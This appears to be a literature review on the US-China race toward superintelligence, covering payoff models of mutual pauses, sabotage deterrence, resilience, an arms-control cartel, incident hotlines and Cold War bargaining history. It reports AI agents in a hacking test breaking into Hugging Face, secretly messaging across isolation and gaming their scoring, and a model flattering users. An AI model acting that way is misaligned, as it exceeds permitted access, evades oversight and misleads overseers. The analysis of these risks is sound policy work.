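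They also argue that the risks of a race go well beyond AI that pursues the wrong goals, and include misuse of obedient AI by a small group, preventive war, a series of shocks that breaks down society, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical safety research alone would solve none of these, and laws and institutions adapt slowly. Racing would also slow the technical research. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

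Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn their case into a series of payoffs, in which the order matters more than the exact numbers:

| Stage of the argument | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Restraint while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
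| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the third row, a state does equally well whether or not it races against a restrained rival, but it does better by racing if its rival races, so a cautious state would race. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the last row, where the value of mutual restraint is raised from 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks and might ease military tension. A sceptic could accept every earlier step and leave that value at 3.

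They argue that nobody can be certain a rival will race no matter what, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. They don't say whether a state should race if it were certain. Writing in 2025, they did not think a real race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave many advanced models away.

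Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view of China in October 2026. They find that Beijing is not obviously trying, at least in public, to be first to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. They also note that Washington repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which is odd for a government that believes it is in a race for survival. The November curbs on renting chips abroad are evidence to the contrary. China's public behaviour also can't rule out a secret project, which is what an American government would worry about.

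### How costly loss of control would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a government would have to consider a disaster before pausing served its own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. It is not an independent check on the arguments above, because Dung co-wrote it and two other co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. But it states its assumptions as formulas, which anyone can test.

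The model has two states, a leader and a follower, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- Δ is the leader's lead in capability, which starts at 0 when the states are level.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. At 1, safely losing the race is worth nothing. At 0, it is as good as winning.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both states pay it, whoever built the AI.
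- σ is uncertainty. When it is high, the leader's lead says less about who will win.
- *s* is the probability that a state's AI is safe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues set it at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster.

In this model, one of the two states still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, and its AI is certain to be safe.

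If *r* is the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

The first part covers the cases where the state wins, safely or disastrously, and the second covers the cases where its rival wins. When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while its rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning as much as adding 0.15 to its lead would.

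Suppose that the two states are level, with a full winner's advantage (*W* = 1) and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins are disasters. Its payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or about 0.69 − 0.12*C*, where *C* is the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. With exact figures, this falls to 0.5, the payoff from pausing, when *C* is 1.59. A mutual pause therefore holds if both governments think that *C* is at least 1.59.

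This condition is fairly easy to meet. With a full winner's advantage, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a disaster −*C*. If *C* is 1.59, the drop from defeat to disaster is 1.59 times the drop from victory to defeat. Anyone who values survival and thinks a disaster would mean human extinction would put *C* much higher. But governments have sometimes talked as if *C* were zero, so that disaster would be no worse than defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a large risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

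Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes, depending on the cost and the size of the lead:

- In Preemption, both states race, because they fear losing more than they fear disaster. At parity this happens when *C* is below 1.59.
- In Trust, each state pauses if the other does and races if the other does. At parity this covers values of *C* from 1.59 to 8.86.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing to trust each other. At parity this requires a *C* above 8.86.
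- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. This needs a gap between the two states.

The trust dilemma is therefore only one possible game. Whether the United States and China are in it depends on how much their leaders fear losing control, and nobody can determine that from the structure of the race.

If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and both states pause, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time. Breaking the pause would raise this to 97 per cent, but a 15 per cent chance of ruining the win outweighs the nine-point gain even when *C* is zero. So if the follower pauses, the leader will pause whatever the value of *C*. The follower has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races while the leader pauses, so it will pause only if *C* is at least 3.56.

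If the follower races, the leader races too when *C* is below 1.35. Above 1.35 the leader pauses anyway, because it would still win 62 per cent of the time. Between 1.35 and 3.56 the result is Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. Above 3.56 both states pause, and trust matters little because the leader would pause whatever the follower did.

These thresholds move a lot when the assumptions change. At parity, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 1.59 to 0.81, and below an advantage of about 0.39 the states pause whatever the cost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about domination would matter most here. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold to 0.76. This uncertainty measures how much luck affects the result, because one of the two states always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formula, although they describe it as uncertainty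 about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Other assumptions favour the pause. The model assumes that pausing would make superintelligence completely safe, which is implausible. If a 5 per cent risk remained after a mutual pause, the threshold at parity would rise to about 2. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, but these surveys didn't measure how much riskier a race would be than a pause. The model also stops when one state succeeds, although the loser might still build a dangerous system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this last limit, and add that a real race would unfold over time and that the two governments might disagree about the danger.

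### If a pause cost the leader its lead

The model's result for unequal states depends on the assumption that the leader keeps exactly the same lead when both states pause. A cap on training might instead let the follower catch up during the pause.

Roussel and colleagues don't work through this case, but their payoff formula can be applied to it. The last two rows below are new calculations with that formula, not results from their paper. They keep the earlier settings except for the odds after a mutual pause. A state that breaks the pause still races from its original position.

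| Situation | The leader pauses if *C* is at least | The follower pauses if *C* is at least | A mutual pause holds from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states are level | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Lead of 0.2, and the pause preserves it | any cost | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Lead of 0.2, and the pause halves it | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lead of 0.2, and the pause erases it | 2.23 | any cost | 2.23 |

When the pause makes the states equal, the leader's chance of winning drops from 88 per cent to 50 per cent, and it accepts only if *C* is at least 2.23. The follower gains so much that it will pause whatever the value of *C*. The leader is now the state most likely to refuse, because the terms of the agreement have changed while the danger of superintelligence has not.

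A pause that erased the lead would still be easier to sustain than one that preserved it, because *C* would need to reach only 2.23 rather than 3.56. A pause that let the leader keep half its lead would be easier to sustain than either. The leader would have a 73 per cent chance of winning afterwards, and both states would accept once *C* reached 0.92. Negotiators might therefore do better to aim for a limit that narrows the gap without closing it. They would need to agree on who is ahead and by how much, which both governments have reasons to keep secret.

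### Whether governments see more danger than before

Everything in the model depends on *C*, and governments act on what they believe, so Roussel and colleagues look for signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gained over 30,000 signatures. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The paper also cites polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley summit, and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards.

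Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and American policy has changed since then. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration, while pursuing dominance in AI, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. If a change of president can reverse the trend, the trend is weak evidence that a stable pause is getting closer.

The events of 2026 are better evidence. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Rendall and colleagues cite this case, along with an incident report from the UK's AI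 Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

A government learns more from incidents like this about how likely AI is to escape control than about how bad that would be. At parity, the model's threshold for a mutual pause falls from 2.93 if racing carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster to 1.59 at 15 per cent and 0.58 at 30 per cent. A government that came to believe the risk was 30 per cent could therefore accept a pause without thinking disaster any worse than it did before.

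But a government could also draw a different lesson from the incident. Hundreds of agents that can work together to break into a company's systems are frightening, but they are also a weapon that a military might want before its rival has it. The incident could raise a government's fear of losing control, which strengthens the case for a limit, and also its estimate of the winner's advantage, which strengthens the case for racing. Roussel and colleagues consider only the first effect.

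Some leaders of AI companies have begun to ask for a slower pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to outside evaluators, and that Sam Altman had agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Amodei's call is consistent with his 2023 warning to Congress against an American pause, because he wants others to slow down as well. Offering restraint if rivals do the same is how a player in a trust dilemma should behave. But the promises cover only evaluators, who don't slow development by themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was meanwhile stressing the importance of accelerating American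 innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

The players in the model are states, and neither government has offered to slow down. There is no public record of Beijing refusing a mutual slowdown, so it is hard to tell how Chinese leaders weigh the danger.

A change of mind in Washington alone would not be enough. Suppose the two states are level, Washington has decided that *C* is 3, and Beijing still thinks it is 0. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington would pause against a racing rival only if it put *C* above 8.86, so it will race too, even though it would now accept a mutual pause. For a mutual pause, both governments have to be worried, and each has to know that the other is.

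## The view that rivals should manage the race without a binding treaty

Other analysts expect the United States and China to keep competing over AI, and doubt that either would accept a treaty limit or could verify the other's compliance. They propose ways to keep the competition from ending in a war or an accident. Some proposals would require the leading country to give up hope of reaching superintelligence alone, while others would require little more than the two governments keeping in contact.

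### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, agree with advocates of racing that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest. But they conclude that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build it, and that if each side expects this, neither has much reason to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

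The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying to find out how far its rival had got. An insider or a hacker might then secretly damage a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, though the three authors think these would probably be unnecessary. A desperate government might then threaten targets unrelated to AI.

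Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think states already deter one another and don't need to negotiate their way into doing so. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, they point out that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify it.

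Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, governments would tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and avoid defences so heavy that they looked like preparation for a rush to build advanced AI. The simplest version of this arrangement needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would lead to one, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in.

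The leader would have to give up a lot. It could keep improving its models, but not through recursive self-improvement, so it would lose its chance at the decisive advantage that made the race worth winning. It would also have to leave some of its most valuable buildings open to attack by its main rival.

Sabotage under MAIM depends on knowing when to strike. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, worry that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks, and David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, who set out both objections, answer that a recursion would take months to years in most projections, and that if it proved faster, openness between governments could support earlier red lines. They add that bad intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with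 or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has adopted MAIM has already decided to sabotage a rival once its spies report that the rival is close, even though those reports may be wrong.

It may also be unclear who carried out an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear red line. They doubt that states could identify a saboteur as easily or retaliate as reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the project fails whoever sabotaged it. This is a good answer if the saboteur only wants the project to fail. But they also suggest that states step up sabotage gradually to show growing alarm, which won't work if the laboratory blames a software fault for a bad training run.

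Critics also doubt that leaders would see a rival's AI project as a mortal threat in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake, and they compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But agencies prepare attacks routinely, whereas a president would have to order one on a nuclear power, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how close anyone is to it. Beijing might have no wish to sabotage the Americans if it were content to let them build AGI first and then make better use of it. It might also attack a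 harmless project that it believed was dangerous.

Another difficulty is that a state loses its project whether it abandons it or carries on and is sabotaged. Rehman and colleagues therefore conclude that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat would still push a determined state towards less risky methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that once a project could resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that when the winner takes everything, each side will rush out an unsafe system to stop the other from going first. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence,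 concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence.

If loss of control were the main danger, much of the case for MAIM would still hold. People seem most likely to lose control during a recursion, so even the leader's allies would want to stop it. But the threat would do nothing about accidents below the red line, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. Covert sabotage might even increase the risk, since a hacker who corrupts a training run can't be sure whether he has damaged the model's abilities or its safeguards.

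### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, give nearly the opposite advice. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Their strategy draws on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable once each superpower could absorb a first strike and still respond. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

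In his earlier paper, Mueller listed ways to make an attack on AI projects look futile, including active defences, concealment, hardened sites and spare capacity in allied countries. He also noted that most of the cost comes up front, that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains, and that private companies may resist measures that slow them down. The leading state would therefore spend money and lose some speed but keep its lead.

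Mueller thinks that most protective measures do little to threaten a rival, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection could look like a drastic escalation. Who is right depends largely on whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage. If it would, putting a project out of a rival's reach removes the rival's last chance to stop it. Otherwise, the rival has no more reason to be alarmed by extra security at a data centre than at a bank.

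In the same collection, James Fearon gives reasons to think that AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. An attack meant to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons would have to succeed the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. Even if missile defences became excellent, a threatened state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon sees no need to panic about coming second in the race, though he accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could themselves be dangerous.

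Mueller's argument calms a leader only if the leader believes it. He advises the country in front not to oversell AGI's military value to a nervous rival. Trump's claim that "whoever wins SI wins" does the opposite, as do companies that promise investors AI will transform the world.

Resilience would not make a loss of control less likely, but it would help somewhat afterward, since a power grid that can withstand hackers can also withstand an AI system that hacks without orders. Frelinger and Mueller rule out restricting the pace of progress, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own.

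### Whether speed makes the race safer

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when neither side can tell what the other has or intends. She draws on the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself and its rival, unable to tell this from preparation for an attack, arms too. She blames this kind of uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. On this view, a shorter wait for AGI means fewer chances to miscalculate. Kreps also expects AGI to help by letting governments simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, so that rivals work from similar forecasts.

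Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the scale of computing. She admits that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also admits that China might prefer secrecy. She suggests small, checkable steps, such as tracking computing and energy use.

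Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger. He writes that companies once held finished models back for months but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the companies might relax their safeguards if others did. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. The superpowers had years to develop nuclear doctrine and diplomacy, but he thinks the balance in AI could change within weeks.

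Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so even a race she considers fast could last a decade. Brundage, by contrast, predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Brundage has the firmer evidence, because companies have already cut corners and there is no evidence yet of an AGI calming a crisis. He accepts that better safety procedures explain some of the shorter tests. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of accident that worries him, but outside investigators published a detailed account of it within weeks, which is the openness Kreps is counting on. People running a secret government project would not be under the same pressure to disclose an accident.

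Kreps would have the leader give up secrecy but not speed. This would be a poor approach if loss of control were the main danger, because moving fast leaves less time for safety research, and published capability scores don't show whether a model will obey. Brundage would have the leader accept common safety standards, outside audits and penalties for cheating, which might include switching off a violator's chips remotely. He intends these measures partly to prevent loss of control, and notes that neither Washington nor Beijing wants the other to lose control of its AI. The measures would be hard to enforce without something close to a binding agreement, so his case against speed brings him close to the treaties that the other proposals in this group try to avoid.

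### A cartel instead of a treaty

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, argue that a treaty on AI itself would fail. Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell weapons from civilian technology without learning much else. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the host's tanks and aircraft. But the same AI model might plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an army, so an inspector would need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. A state would have to reveal military and commercial secrets to its rival to prove that it was complying. Vaynman and Volpe call this problem the "dead zone" for arms control. Brundage is more hopeful about inspection, because large-scale training needs huge numbers of chips from a few makers.

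Vaynman and Volpe propose that a small group of leading states and companies, which they call a cartel, set standards for AI in weapons and leave the rest of AI alone. The standards might require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware, or give reasons for their decisions that people can check. Members would refuse to supply military AI to countries that ignored the standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, attaches conditions to sales of nuclear technology.

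Their historical example is rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in underground silos to survive an attack and keeping liquid-fuelled space launchers above ground, which let observers tell them apart. Neither side did this to help inspectors, but Vaynman and Volpe think governments could now make such choices for that purpose.

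Companies might join out of self-interest. American chemical firms stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the United States stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention and they lost access to regulated markets. Governments buy a lot of AI and could favour suppliers that met the cartel's standards.

Vaynman and Volpe concede that the cartel could work only if being first to AGI did not let a state overwhelm its rivals. That condition excludes the case that most worries advocates of racing. They also say that the rules must not expose companies' private information in ways that create new weaknesses, yet they suggest regular audits of military AI. Those audits could run into the same secrecy problem that led them to give up on a treaty.

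The leader would give up little beyond the chance to hide military AI behind commercial products. The cartel would do almost nothing about loss of control, because its standards would keep weapons distinguishable from other products without limiting how capable AI becomes. A company could meet every standard and still build a civilian system that nobody could stop.

### Hotlines and incident notices

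The least demanding proposals would have governments communicate when something goes wrong, as the US-China incident line that American officials announced plans for in September is meant to do. The proposals are modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. Brundage sees a warning in the fact that it took a near-disaster to get that hotline built.

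The record between the United States and China is worse. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that the two governments announced a telephone link between their presidents in 1998, but calls went unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China did not use it in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, or in 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a veteran American diplomat recalls that Beijing also suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate after the Pelosi visit. A line for AI incidents could also go unused when the two governments most needed it.

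Several authors care more about regular meetings than about a hotline. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing forum modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks can last if they happen on a schedule, keep to a narrow subject and offer both sides something useful. Kelly and colleagues likewise argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Logogram notes that the officials on existing hotlines lack the expertise to judge an AI incident, and the governments have no shared definition of one. These problems would be much easier to settle at a routine meeting than during an emergency.

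Some proposals go a little beyond talk. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that each country test any AI that helps with nuclear, military or crisis decisions for a tendency to escalate and for bias against particular countries. Neither side would have to share models, code or classified data. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, would start with a discussion of how to test models for extreme risks. It cites tests by Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his own company's.

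These measures would disadvantage the leader very little. Admitting to an incident is embarrassing and might reveal how capable a system is, but it doesn't slow development. The measures would also help if loss of control is the main danger, since neither government gains if the other mistakes a runaway system for an attack. However, a hotline is useful only after something has gone wrong. Lawfare recommends it as a second layer of defence behind prevention, and Brundage warns that a flash war could be over before anyone used it.

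Notices of smaller incidents may do more good than calls in a major emergency. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause depends on how much each government fears losing control, and each must also know that the other is afraid. If an American official tells a Chinese counterpart that a laboratory has lost track of its AI agents, the Chinese official learns something about the technology, and also that Washington is worried enough to admit the incident.

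## Whether the state that expects to win is the one that refuses

A government gives up so little by telling a rival about an accident that its place in the race hardly affects whether it will do so. It would give up far more under a binding cap on training or research, and people who doubt that states would accept one usually expect the state that thinks it is winning to refuse. Some historical cases fit that expectation, but leading states have also proposed limits that states behind them rejected, and in 1972 one leading state accepted a limit on one weapon while refusing a limit on another.

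### When both sides expect to win

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that both sides lose something by fighting, so in almost any war there was some settlement they would both have preferred. A good theory of war has to explain why they failed to reach it. A technology race also uses up both sides' money and makes them less safe, so it raises the same question.

Suppose, to adapt Fearon's example, that winning the race is worth 100, racing costs each state 15, win or lose, and an agreement would split the prize equally, giving each state 50. A state that puts its chance of winning at *p* values the race at 100*p* − 15, so it refuses the agreement once *p* is above 65 per cent. If both states think they have a 70 per cent chance, each values the race at 55 and both refuse. They can't both be right, because their real chances add up to 100 per cent. Scholars of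 war call this mutual optimism.

No split can satisfy both states, since each wants at least 55 and there is only 100 to share. With these costs, that is true whenever their estimates add up to more than 130 per cent.

A state that expects to win is much easier to make a deal with if its rival also expects it to win. If both governments think the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning, Washington wants at least a 55 per cent share and Beijing would settle for 15 per cent. Washington would therefore reject an equal split but accept 60 per cent. Expecting to win raises the share a state demands, but it rules out an agreement only when the rival is too hopeful about its own chances to concede that share.

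The cost of racing matters as much as the odds. If both governments decided that the danger of losing control raised the cost of racing to 30 each, a state would refuse an equal split only if it put its chances of winning above 80 per cent. The two states that each put their chances at 70 per cent would then both sign.

Fearon argues that two governments with the same information should roughly agree on each side's odds of winning a war, but each has reasons to hide or exaggerate what it knows. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to nearly 150 per cent. Japan knew far more about Russian forces in the region than Russia knew about Japan's. Sharing that knowledge might have persuaded the Tsar to compromise, but it would also have shown him which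 weaknesses to repair. He made no real concessions, and Japan went to war.

A state leading an AI race would have the same difficulty proving its lead. The best proof would be an unreleased model, but showing it to a rival would help the rival copy it. Boasting would not convince the rival, because a government that was behind would boast too. Fearon notes that German officials in July 1914 dismissed Russian warnings as bluster for this reason.

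Fearon doesn't think analysts who have seen the same facts can disagree about the odds and all be fully rational. He attributes such disagreements to the limits of human reasoning. Those limits probably matter more for AGI than for war, because generals can study hundreds of past wars, while nobody has seen a race to AGI finish.

A more serious objection is that the gains from winning may be impossible to split. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that a new technology could shift power so suddenly that it makes little sense to think of states bargaining over shares, since sixty per cent of a decisive military advantage doesn't mean much. Fearon's reply is that states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* analyses one such bargain,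 in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only when the gap between them is of certain sizes.

States that agree about the odds may still fail to reach a deal if they don't trust each other to keep it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, treats this distrust as a greater danger than disagreement about the odds.

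### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

If neither state had any idea who would win, each would put its chances at 50 per cent, value the race at 35 and gladly accept 50. In the 1980s the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, writing about constitutions, called such a situation the "veil of uncertainty". People choosing a voting rule that will last for generations can't tell whether they will usually be in the majority or the minority, so they have a selfish reason to choose one that is fair to both. The idea resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that the uncertainty is real, whereas Rawls asked people to imagine that they didn't know their place in society.

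The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements, arguing that governments find it easier to agree on rules when they can't predict how the rules will affect them. This suggests that states should negotiate limits on a technology early, and that a general rule meant to last for decades may be easier to agree on than a narrow one that expires in three years. The model of Roussel and colleagues gives this some support. When uncertainty doubles in the model, a disaster has to look only about half as bad for two evenly matched states to pause.

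Governments that know too little to guess the winner may also know too little to see the danger, in which case they have no reason to negotiate. Both governments also have to admit that they are uncertain. A president who tells voters his country is a year ahead will find it awkward to negotiate as if the race were even.

### What states do when they learn who is ahead

Emery-Xu and colleagues studied how knowledge of a rival's strength affects the risks that states take. They started from the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the team with the highest score always wins, and added luck. Their "decisiveness" parameter measures how reliably a higher score brings victory. By their formula, a state whose score is 0.2 above its rival's has a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5 and 88 per cent when it is 10.

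As in the earlier model, states can raise their scores by skimping on safety. When luck matters a lot, this hardly improves their chances of winning, so they mostly don't do it. Risk therefore usually rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues think risk rose this way in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940 scientists' estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It then spent far more on building one, and safety received a smaller share.

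Armstrong and his colleagues found that two fierce rivals run at least as much risk when each can see the other's capability as when each knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in very decisive races, where luck matters little. In one simulation with strong enmity, seeing each other's capability made the race more dangerous when decisiveness was above about 6 and safer when it was below. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when luck matters more. Inspections might therefore make an AI race safer in its early years and more dangerous near the end.

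When each state in the model knows only its own capability, stronger states take more precautions because they can lose some speed and still have a good chance of winning. The danger comes from states that suspect they are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of 1957, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

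Followers that are visibly far behind may accept limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this to explain why countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, didn't race for them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered such countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, similarly finds that a follower holds back until it has caught up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable.

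These historical examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one to fit each situation. The states in the model also can't sign agreements, which the paper leaves to future work. The paper shows that a confident leader can be careful, but not that the leader would promise its rival to be careful.

### The warheads that SALT left out

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One of them froze each side's missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. It did not limit MIRVs, missiles that can aim each of several warheads at a different target. The United States had been testing MIRVs since 1968, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested any.

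The United States was behind in launchers but well ahead in warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, cites a White House letter that gave totals of about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

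Some American officials had wanted a ban. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. He warned that if negotiators left some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon would not let him put the proposal to the Soviets.

Congress also wanted a ban, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to reject. It would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing but no inspectors. The United States was about to finish its tests, so the American version would have let it keep making warheads while preventing the Soviet Union from ever testing one. The Soviet version would have let Soviet engineers catch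 up.

*MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) quotes Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalling that Kissinger teased him about how clever it was to propose banning something only the Americans had.

Verification was a weaker obstacle than the White House made it seem. A committee of outside advisers under John McCloy told Nixon that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors on the ground. This would work only if the ban covered tests, which are hard to hide. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive concluded that nobody could adequately check a ban on deployment alone, except perhaps through highly intrusive inspections.

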